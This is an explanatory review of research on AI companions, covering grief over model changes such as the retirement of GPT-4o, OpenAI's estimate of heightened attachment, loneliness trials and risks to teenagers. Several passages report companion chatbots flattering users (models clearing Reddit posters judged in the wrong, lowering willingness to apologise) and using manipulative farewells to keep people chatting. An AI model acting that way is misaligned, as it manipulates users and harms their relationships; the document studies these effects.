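When a companion turned cold, people mourned it less if they could have the old version back, though still much more than they mourned an unchanged companion. When the companion had not changed, the option to go back increased mourning. The researchers suggest the offer made people suspect that the company had altered something.

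In another experiment, 302 users imagined an upgrade. Some read that their companion now understood language better, and their average mourning score was 21, compared with 14 for people whose companion had not changed. Others read that their companion could now talk to over 8,000 users at once and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them. This group averaged 40, although they agreed that the new version was technically more capable. A technical improvement can therefore hurt users if it changes how they see the relationship.

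These people were predicting how they would feel about an imaginary update. The Reddit posts came from people who had experienced a real one, but only from those who chose to write about it. Both kinds of evidence show that changing a companion can cause grief, but neither gives a good estimate of how many users would feel it.

### The replacement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users of the general-purpose assistant felt similar grief. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August.

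About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described dependence on it for work, and some did both. One person who had used it as a creative partner in a business called its sudden removal "a huge blow". These people wanted the model back for different reasons, and OpenAI could have helped those who depended on it for work with another model that wrote equally well.

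Many were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Lai argues that this turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights, and it may help explain why the movement grew quickly. The sample came from only 381 accounts, all using a hashtag calling for the model's return, so the 27% describes protesters' posts rather than those of ChatGPT users in general.

Replika's users seem to have taken their loss harder. *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), by the researchers who had earlier studied Replika, compares the changes to Replika and ChatGPT. De Freitas, a co-author, writes that both changes provoked a backlash, but that Replika users expressed more sadness and more often described losing their companion entirely. This fits with how people use the two products, since someone who asks ChatGPT for spreadsheet formulas has less reason to grieve when it changes.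 On both services, people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to plead for the old version's return.

Some ChatGPT users tried to move their companion to the new model, GPT-5. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, describes members sharing ways to do this. The study also quotes a user who tried, but GPT-5 told her that it was not the same as the partner she had lost.

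OpenAI gave paying subscribers GPT-4o back within days, much as Luka had let earlier users return to their old Replikas. But OpenAI later retired the model, so people who were still attached to it lost it anyway.

There was also a safety case for the change. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 was better than its predecessor at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. A colder model may protect people who are not yet attached but hurt those who already are. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper on how AI relationships end, no platform has deliberately designed an ending that gives users closure. A company could at least warn people in advance and give them time to say goodbye. In the British trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye after only a month.

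### OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment

Posts on Reddit and X show what grief looks like but give little idea of how common strong attachment is. OpenAI can search the conversations of everyone who uses ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people, as Platformer pointed out.

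To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote a guide that separates healthy use from concerning use. One sign of concerning use is an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI then looked for conversations that matched them.

OpenAI warned that small measurement errors can greatly distort estimates of a problem this rare. For example, a detector might find 80 of the 100 heavily attached users in a group of 100,000. If it also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other 99,900, it would add about 100 more. It would then report about 180 users, or 0.18% instead of the true 0.1%, and more than half of them would be false alarms. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so we can't tell whether its 0.15% figure is too high or too low.

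The detector could also miss many people. A man who chats with ChatGPT about football every night may never write anything that shows he has stopped seeing his friends. And because the estimate covers a single week, the number of people affected over a year should be higher.

OpenAI's figure is less than a hundredth of the 23% in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but the two figures measure very different things. The researchers in the trial asked participants to chat every weekday and counted anyone whose sadness rose while their enjoyment fell. OpenAI looked for signs of much stronger attachment among all its users, including people who only wanted practical help, such as with a recipe.

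OpenAI said in October 2025 that its estimate could change materially as its methods and users changed, but it does not appear to have published a newer one. At the same rate, the figure for ChatGPT's current billion weekly users would be 1.5 million people. The true rate may well be different now, because OpenAI has since changed both the model and its safeguards.

### Coding conversations for overreliance

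Excessive use is hard to identify because the same sentence can be harmless or worrying. "I feel better after talking to you" might come from someone who talks to a chatbot once a month or someone who talks to nobody else. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, try to distinguish such cases using what people write. They define reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and overreliance as reliance that becomes more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy.

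The study drew on earlier research to list 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance and, separately, 35 harms. Keeping the lists separate made it possible to check how often the behaviours and harms occur together. A harm counts only if the conversation links it to the AI, so a user's remark that she has had a terrible week at work doesn't count on its own.

The researchers studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding conversations that were purely role-play. Three to five people labelled each user message in context, and a label was kept only if most of them agreed on it.

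This table gives eight of the 14 behaviours. Some of the examples come from the study and others are invented.

| Behaviour | Example | Conversations, out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | Asking to hear about its "life as a spy" | 58 |
| Sharing private life | Describing a family conflict over many messages | 35 |
| Trusting its personal advice | Accepting its view of a relationship as reliable | 22 |
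| Depending on it for comfort | Asking it for reassurance after a bad day | 16 |
| Deferring to it about feelings | Asking it whether a worry is "overthinking" | 13 |
| Claiming exclusivity | Writing that only the AI understands | 5 |
| Saying that other people are unnecessary | Writing that there is no need to tell a friend | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | Writing that it is impossible to stay away | 1 |

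At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations, or 63.2%. The most common behaviours are things that almost anyone might do with a companion app, and those that best fit the definition of overreliance were rare, so the 63.2% figure does not measure how many of these people were overreliant. Most conversations contained few coded messages, and five conversations contained 61% of them. This suggests that the number and mix of labels is a better indicator of overreliance than the presence of any single label.

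Coders found harm in 12 conversations (10.5%), most commonly negative emotions. One man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it asked for his name, which left him feeling unheard as well as heartbroken. Another user was sad to be confiding in an AI because it seemed that she had nobody else. She may already have been lonely, and the chatbot may have made her notice it. The coding can record her sadness, but it can't show whether she would have been happier without the chatbot.

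Some of the overlap between the two lists comes from how Nguyen and colleagues wrote them. The 14 behaviours include "emotional dependence" and the 35 harms include "dependency". These describe nearly the same thing, so it is unsurprising that they occurred together 11 times. The links between behaviours and other harms, such as distress or lost confidence, are more informative, but they come from very few people.

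The conversations also provide little evidence of how dependence develops. Of the 63 people whose records included usable timestamps, half had donated chats covering a few hours or less. Records that short can't show whether someone who asks a chatbot for comfort once will keep doing so.

Companies would need software to apply a scheme like this to millions of users. Nguyen and colleagues tested three openly available language models, and at least one set-up met their standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. They made the task easier than it would be in practice by making one in five test messages a real example. Even then, the models found none of the six messages in which someone wrote about not needing other people or returned compulsively to the AI.

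## Whether AI companions replace human relationships

Researchers can learn little from chat logs about whether a user still sees her friends, so to find out whether companions replace people, they have to look at the rest of her social life.

### Substitution, addition and practice

Suppose a man moves to a new city for work and talks to a companion app for an hour every evening. The app might replace calls to his brother (substitution), or it might add to the company he already has. It might also give him practice, if the conversations make him confident enough to go to a colleague's party. The app could affect him in each of these ways in different months.

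Researchers could test these possibilities by giving AI companions to a random half of a large group and counting everyone's calls, messages and meetings with other people for several months. If companions substitute for human contact, the people given one should have less of it than the rest. If companions are an addition to human contact, both halves should have about the same amount. If companions serve as practice, the people given one should have more human contact, perhaps after a delay.

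Most studies of AI companions measure loneliness, which psychologists define as a gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want. A companion could narrow that gap by leading a user to spend more time with people, or by making the user want less human company. In the second case, the user would feel less lonely while seeing fewer people, so a fall in loneliness doesn't rule out the possibility that the companion is replacing human relationships.

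### Why a correlation cannot give the direction of cause

People who use chatbots for company tend to have lower wellbeing than people who don't. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a commentary on such research, gives a correlation of −0.47 between wellbeing and naming companionship as the main reason for using a chatbot.

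An invented example shows how such a correlation can mislead. In a town of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of the other 800 download a companion app. Even if the app has no effect on anyone, 100 of its 180 users (56%) will be lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%). If 20 of the lonely users are no longer lonely because of the app, 44% of users will still be lonely, compared with 12% of non-users, so a survey could make a helpful app look harmful.

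Lonely people seem to seek out AI companions. In a survey of student Replika users that De Freitas cites, 90% were lonely, compared with 53% of comparable students. Something else could also cause both loneliness and companion use. For example, a divorce can leave someone lonely and with more free evenings.

### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to different activities. In one experiment, paid online workers spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion or another worker, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. Another group chatted with an AI that they believed was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after.

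| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| AI believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The AI companion and the stranger did about equally well, but with around 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for either. The stranger was also another worker doing a paid task, whom the participant had no reason to expect to meet again, so the experiment did not compare the chatbot with a friend.

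The largest drop came from the AI posing as a human, which might suggest that people get more comfort when they think they are talking to a person. But only 37% of those who talked to it were fooled, and the researchers left out the rest. The people it fooled may simply have had better conversations.

In a second experiment, 314 people completed a week of daily 15-minute chats, while 362 others only reported their loneliness once a day. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each chat, most sharply on the first day. It also declined gradually over the week in both groups, but no faster among the chatbot users.

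People's loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before their daily chats, while the group without a chatbot scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. The chats did relieve loneliness, but most of the relief had gone by the following day. People who had talked to the chatbot on previous days don't seem to have started the next session any less lonely than people who had no chatbot.

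In a further experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues tested what makes a chatbot relieve loneliness by giving the same language model three different sets of instructions. It reduced loneliness by 8.7 points as a caring companion and by 2.1 points as a general assistant that avoided emotional replies. It had no effect when limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People rated how far they felt heard at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the general assistant and 12 with the limited version. Feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than how competent the chatbot seemed.

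People who rate their loneliness twice in 20 minutes might guess what the researchers hope to find, so the team ran another experiment that asked only after the chat. It again found less loneliness with the companion.

### Six weeks with a wellness app

The most encouraging evidence over a longer period comes from Flourish, the app that never tried to stop users leaving in the farewell audit. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to get the app immediately or join a waiting list. After six weeks, according to De Freitas, a co-author, students with the app were less lonely and had better general wellbeing than those without it. They also felt more connected to their university, as we'd expect if the app added to their social lives or helped them practise.

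The findings call for caution because a waiting list is an undemanding comparison and the company behind Flourish employs two of the researchers, including the lead author.

Even if the result holds up, it may not apply to Replika or Character.AI, because Flourish offers short exercises meant to prevent mental distress and so resembles a self-help course more than a romantic partner. A company could presumably build a companion that helps people over six weeks, but this trial doesn't show that the popular ones do.

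### A chatbot against a fellow student

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of British Columbia with 296 students in their first semester, when many are still looking for friends. For two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day.

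The researchers had tried to make Sam an ideal friend by instructing it to listen actively, validate feelings and show care without judging. Students in both texting groups averaged eight to ten messages a day, according to PsyPost, so those texting a human were not simply talking more.

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% among both those who texted the chatbot Sam and those who wrote in a journal. Without the journal group for comparison, the drop among Sam's users might have been mistaken for a small benefit of the chatbot.

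De Freitas objects that the students paired with a peer had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting seems the more serious problem, because it may explain part of the result. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made little difference to how much people liked the chatbot.

De Freitas also suggests that a peer may offer something a chatbot can't, such as a way into a wider circle of friends. A first-year who gets on with her texting partner might meet his flatmates. This would help explain why a stranger did so much better than the chatbot here but no better in the 15-minute experiment, where the two people did not share a campus.

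Another explanation is that feeling heard differs from feeling known. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of "being known by another person". A student may feel that Sam understood her bad day perfectly and still be aware that nobody at the university knows about it.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of ChatGPT's social effects. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences).

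The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned participants to choose their own topics, to get a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for, or to get an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology. Combining the three ways of talking with the three kinds of topic gave nine groups.

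The researchers did not assign the amount of use. People could stop after a minute or carry on, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. The assigned conditions did affect this somewhat:

| Condition | Average minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 |
| Own choice of topic | 6.02 |
| Personal topics | 5.12 |
| Impersonal topics | 4.92 |

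In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used a voice chatbot ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after allowing for time spent. They also reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. In the revised version, they detected no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. This result should replace the earlier ones, which people still quote.

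The earlier analysis could have made voice look better than it was. Voice led people to chat for longer, so six minutes a day was typical for someone using the engaging voice but high for someone typing. At six minutes a day, the analysis was therefore comparing typical voice users with unusually keen text users. If keen users tend to be lonelier, voice will seem to protect people from loneliness even if it has no effect.

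The revision still found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. In the first version's figures, they were lonelier, socialised less and showed more problematic use, and amount of use was most strongly linked to emotional dependence.

The researchers controlled for participants' initial loneliness, which removes some of the selection problem but not all. A woman whose closest friend moved abroad in the second week might well have talked to ChatGPT more and been lonelier by the fourth because of the move, and adjusting for her first-day score would not account for that. OpenAI itself described the links with heavy use as correlations, not causal effects.

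The average participant socialised slightly less by the end of the month and was also slightly less lonely. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, these changes don't show that ChatGPT took the place of people and eased the loneliness that resulted. As the researchers acknowledge, the changes could equally have come from holidays or the time of year.

The trial therefore doesn't show whether using ChatGPT reduces human contact, but it suggests that switching from text to voice, or from personal to impersonal topics, makes little difference over a month of light use. Kirk and colleagues similarly found no difference in wellbeing between users of warm and cold chatbots.

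### A comparison with word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who talked to Replika with a control group who played word games such as Wordle. The 155 people who finished the 21-day study did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

The trial detected no effect on loneliness or relationships, but with fewer than 80 people in each group, it could have missed a small effect in either direction.

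After one week and again after two, people using Replika reported a stronger desire for someone to talk to than people playing word games did (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), though the gap had disappeared by the end of the study. The early difference suggests that Replika was not substituting for other company, since people would be expected to want that company less if Replika had satisfied their need for it.

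This could mean that talking to Replika made them want more conversation, which would support the idea that it serves as practice, or that it reminded them of something they lacked. The questions were about whether people wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now", and a cheerful person planning to ring a friend might give the same answers as a miserable one with nobody to ring.

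The trial also shows why users' own accounts of the benefits need checking. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported greater benefits to their relationships with family and friends, but their answers to a separate questionnaire about their social lives showed no corresponding difference. They may have noticed benefits too subtle for the questionnaire to detect, or they may have credited Replika with benefits because they liked it.

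### Following people for a year

Three weeks may be too short for a friendship to lapse. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

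Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness or chatbot use rises first. If loneliness leads people to chatbots, a rise in loneliness in January should tend to precede more chatbot use in May. If chatbots make people lonelier, more use in January should precede more loneliness in May. Both can be true, in which case a lonely person's loneliness and chatbot use could keep increasing each other.

Folk and Dunn found evidence that emotional isolation and social use of chatbots reinforce each other when they measured isolation with a single question. Isolation predicted more social use of chatbots four months later, and more use predicted more isolation four months after that. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

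In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to one measure capturing something more stable than the other. A few months of chatting might change how isolated someone feels without changing her more settled sense of whether she belongs. That is plausible, but a single question is also a noisier measure than a longer scale. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

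They also checked whether events such as a break-up or a move might be driving both changes. People who had been through a major life event did not go on to use chatbots more, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. This makes the most obvious alternative explanation less likely, but slower changes that nobody would record as an event, such as a marriage growing distant over a year, could still be responsible.

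Only 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys. Most participants did not use chatbots socially, so the panel, unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, included a comparison group. But the people in that group had chosen not to use chatbots socially, and Folk and Dunn could not make the groups alike by random assignment.

The researchers suspect that easy conversations with chatbots take the place of more rewarding ones with people. But they mainly asked people how they felt, so the year of data supports a link between chatbot use and feeling isolated better than it supports this explanation.

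### Rehearsing a hard conversation

The clearest evidence for practice comes from an experiment by Dunn and two colleagues, described in the same Association for Psychological Science article. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

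Dunn thinks the rehearsal mainly helped people work out how to begin. The chatbots were often more agreeable than real people, but this did not make participants think less of the actual conversation, even when it differed from the rehearsal. Since the comparison group did no preparation, it's possible that ten minutes with a notebook would have worked as well. Still, the experiment measured something people did with another person, which few of the other studies did.

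### Sycophancy and apologies

Companions could also affect relationships through the advice they give, even in short conversations. A man who has left his sister out of a family party might ask a chatbot whether he was wrong. If it tells him he had every right, he may never apologise to her.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how readily 11 language models take the user's side. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more than human advisers did. The researchers also gave them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models cleared the writer in 51% of them. (Because the test left out people whom the forum had cleared, it can't show how often the models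 would blame someone unfairly.)

They then ran two experiments on how this affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written one such post and read an AI reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with an AI for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

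| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28% lower) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The smaller effect for real conflicts makes sense, since people know more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does and have had time to make up their minds. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain why people felt less need to apologise.

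A warm, friendly tone made no difference to how right people thought they were. This matters for companion design, because it suggests that a chatbot could be affectionate without taking the user's side in every quarrel. (That may be hard to achieve in practice, since Kirk and colleagues found that making a model warmer also made it more sycophantic.)

The main difficulty is the comparison in the live experiment, where Cheng and colleagues instructed the other AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment included neither a neutral adviser nor a group that talked to no one. The 10% gap could therefore mean that flattery discouraged people from apologising, that criticism encouraged them to, or both. In some of the real conflicts, the user may also have been in the right, in which case an apology would not have been the better outcome.

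The researchers also measured only people's intentions, not whether they acted on them. Even so, the two kinds of advice led people to different views of the same kind of quarrel, and people preferred the advice that made reconciliation less likely. Someone who rehearses a hard conversation with a sycophantic chatbot could become more willing to start it but less willing to apologize.

### Why the results seem to conflict

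Research on AI companions has led to headlines that they cure loneliness and headlines that they cause it. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how long the studies lasted, what the researchers compared the chatbot with and what they measured.

| Study | Length | Compared with | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single chat | 15 minutes | A stranger, YouTube or nothing | Less lonely straight afterwards |
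| De Freitas and colleagues, daily chats | 1 week | A daily survey | Less lonely after each chat, with no build-up |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | A fellow student or a journal | Worse than the student, same as the journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | No significant difference between versions |
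| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | A waiting list | Less lonely, more connected |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | No assigned comparison | More isolated on one measure, no change on another |

Timing explains the sharpest contrast. The 15-minute experiment measured people at the moment of relief, while Li and colleagues looked for a change over two weeks. A person can feel better after every chat without being any less lonely at the end of the month.

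The choice of comparison matters nearly as much. A chatbot compares well with sitting alone with one's thoughts, but poorly with talking to a student who might become a friend. The fairer comparison depends on the user. A night-shift worker awake at four in the morning may have no one else to talk to. A first-year student in a hall of residence has hundreds of other people to text, and could lose a good deal if a chatbot takes the place of one of them.

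The Flourish trial is harder to reconcile with the other findings because it found benefits after six weeks. But it compared app users with people on a waiting list, who were easy to outperform, and the app's exercises may have helped in ways that open-ended chat does not. The year-long panel points the other way, but it followed people who had chosen to use chatbots, so unmeasured loneliness could explain at least part of the result.

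The trials also recruited mostly ordinary adults and students rather than people who had sought out a companion chatbot. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 71.5% of participants had never used one. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely, and they have the most to gain from company at any hour and perhaps the fewest friends.

There is little evidence on whether AI companions replace human relationships, because hardly any studies have measured people's contact with other people. The OpenAI and MIT trial asked participants how much they socialised but had no group without a chatbot, while the trials with such a group mostly asked how people felt. Finding no effect on loneliness can't settle the question, since someone could feel as lonely as before while phoning their brother half as often.

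A larger trial of Flourish may narrow the gap. Flourish Science plans to enrol 2,500 students in its *Study of Student Flourishing* and compare the app alone with the app plus a human buddy. The company is paying for the trial, whose listed outcomes include loneliness and belonging. If the researchers also recorded how often students called or met their friends, they could see whether the app was taking time away from those friendships.

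## Why children and teenagers may be more at risk

The main trials of companion chatbots recruited adults and university students, who have had years of practice at making friends, quarrelling with them and making up. A 13-year-old has had much less. Critics of companion AI argue that she is both more likely to become dependent on a chatbot and more likely to suffer lasting harm if she does. These two claims need separate evidence. She might be no more prone to dependence than her mother but be harmed more by it, because she would miss experiences her mother has already had.

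### The developmental argument

Each of the argument's four steps starts from something psychologists know about teenagers and adds a much less tested inference about chatbots.

Teenagers are especially sensitive to what people their own age think of them. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had people play a driving game alone or with friends present. Having friends present increased risk-taking more among teenagers than among adults. A chatbot that constantly admires its user might therefore appeal more to a 15-year-old than to a 40-year-old. But the friends in the experiment were real, and a chatbot's praise may matter less because no classmate will hear it. Some teenagers also use chatbots to get away from other people's opinions. In a survey by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, 14% of teenage users said they liked AI companions because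 they don't judge (Robb and Mann, 2025, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*).

The second step is impulse control, which improves on average through the teenage years and into the early twenties, so a 14-year-old may find it harder than an adult to close an app at one in the morning. But the experiments on manipulative farewells tested only adults, so they can't show whether a cliffhanger keeps teenagers chatting longer than adults. In another Common Sense Media survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 42% of children who used AI daily said they would find it hard to give it up for a month. That included AI for homework and search results, and the survey had no adults for comparison.

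Third, teenagers are working out who they are, partly by trying out roles and telling stories about themselves. A companion that plays along could help with this or push them in a direction they would not otherwise have taken. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) collects Reddit posts that seem to show both. One user tried different pronouns in a chat, found it less awkward than trying them with a person, and concluded that their assigned gender did not fit. Another was uncomfortable about starting to resemble the characters they played. Teenagers have always imitated people in novels and bands, but a companion also replies to them and changes to suit them.

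Children get better at settling disputes by negotiation with age, and friendships give them much of the practice. A boy who falls out with a friend over a borrowed bike has to see the friend's side or risk losing him. After a quarrel with a chatbot, he can usually carry on at once without having to do this. In experiments on adults, sycophantic advice also made people less willing to apologise. But this could harm his development only if the chatbot replaced much of his time with friends. Among the AI companion users that Robb and Mann surveyed, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and only 6% spent less.

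The age differences found so far slightly support the argument. Robb and Mann report that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted AI companions' information or advice quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of 15- to 17-year-olds. This fits the idea that younger users are more easily influenced, but trusting advice isn't the same as being dependent.

Children under 13 may have more basic trouble understanding what they are talking to. In Common Sense's 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, only 35% knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones. Common Sense did not ask adults, many of whom might also get this wrong.

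### What the surveys count

The best-known figure on teenagers comes from Robb and Mann's survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025, in which 72% said they had used an AI companion. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters" and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, but added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. A teenager who had only once asked ChatGPT to play a character might reasonably have said yes.

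The figure falls quickly as the question becomes narrower:

| What Robb and Mann counted | Share of all teenagers surveyed |
|---|---|
| Had ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Used one for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| Used one every day | 13% |
| Used one for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Used or saw one as a friend or best friend | 9% |
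| Used one for romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |

Teenagers' most common reasons for using AI companions were entertainment (30% of users) and curiosity (28%). Only 6% said that the companions helped them feel less lonely, although they could choose up to three reasons. The 72% figure is therefore a useful measure of how many teenagers have come across this kind of AI, but a poor guide to how many have formed a bond with it.

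More recent surveys have asked different questions of different age groups. Common Sense ran two in 2026. The first, in March, asked 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 about AI in general. The second asked 1,211 people of the same ages about screen media as a whole. Youth AI Safety Institute published the results in October in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people (Век, *Исследование*, 2026) aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the findings. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). The JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, surveyed 5,500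 schoolchildren (NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026).

| Survey and source | Ages and place | Date | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense (Robb and Mann) | 13–17, US | April–May 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Common Sense (Common Sense Media) | 9–17, US | March 2026 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users |
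| Common Sense (Youth AI Safety Institute) | 9–12, US | Published October 2026 | Ever used an "AI chatbot or companion" | Nearly half |
| Young Life (Crossmap News) | Adolescents and young adults, 11 countries | Published September 2026 | Say they have an AI companion | More than a third |
| JED Foundation (NPR) | 9–17, US schools | Reported October 2026 | Used AI for schoolwork, and also for company or when distressed | Nearly two thirds |
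| Gallup (Gault) | 15–22, 16 countries | Published November 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

Several of these results are close to a third, but they don't confirm each other. In the March survey, 86% of children used AI and 37% of those had discussed feelings or problems with it, or about 32% of all children. Gallup's 33% is for using AI as a companion, and its sample includes adults up to age 22. A 12-year-old who once asked ChatGPT what to do about a bully would count toward the first figure but probably not the second.

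In the March survey, a quarter of the children who had discussed feelings with AI said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. That is about 8% of all children surveyed, close to the 9% of teenagers in 2025 who treated an AI companion as a friend.

The two Common Sense surveys from 2026 show how much results can vary between similar surveys. In March, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds said they had used AI chatbots. The October figure for "chatbot or companion" was lower, at nearly half, even though the category is broader. The share of children who have ever used a chatbot is unlikely to fall in seven months, so the gap probably reflects differences in the questions or samples. For the same reason, comparing the 2025 figure with a 2026 one would not show whether companion use is growing.

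### Loneliness and friendship

In Gallup's survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup cautioned that it could not tell why. Common Sense found a similar pattern among children for AI use of any kind. Of those who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never.

Gallup also found that 93% of young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the 33% who used AI as a companion must have had one too. Even if everyone without such a friendship used AI this way, 26 of every 33 companion users would still have one. Someone can have a good friend and still be lonely, however.

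The JED Foundation's survey found that students who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, the foundation's head of research, told NPR that these data also can't show whether AI use worsens mental health or poor mental health leads students to use AI. But some of the young people who confide in chatbots are at serious risk, and a bad reply could do them serious harm even if chatbots don't make the average teenager unhappier.

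### Teenagers who describe being unable to stop

In September 2026, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi published the largest study of teenagers' own accounts of overreliance. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for words suggesting attachment, distress or overuse. A language model then picked out posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of parents and exams. After further filtering, the researchers used software to help sort 17,053 short quotations from 3,930 posts into seven themes.

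| Theme | Posts, out of 3,930 |
|---|---|
| Guilt, stigma, trouble at school or loss of control | 1,730 |
| Emotional support that is always available | 1,553 |
| Effects on relationships, wellbeing and sense of reality | 844 |
| Characters falling into romantic, sexual or gender stereotypes | 801 |
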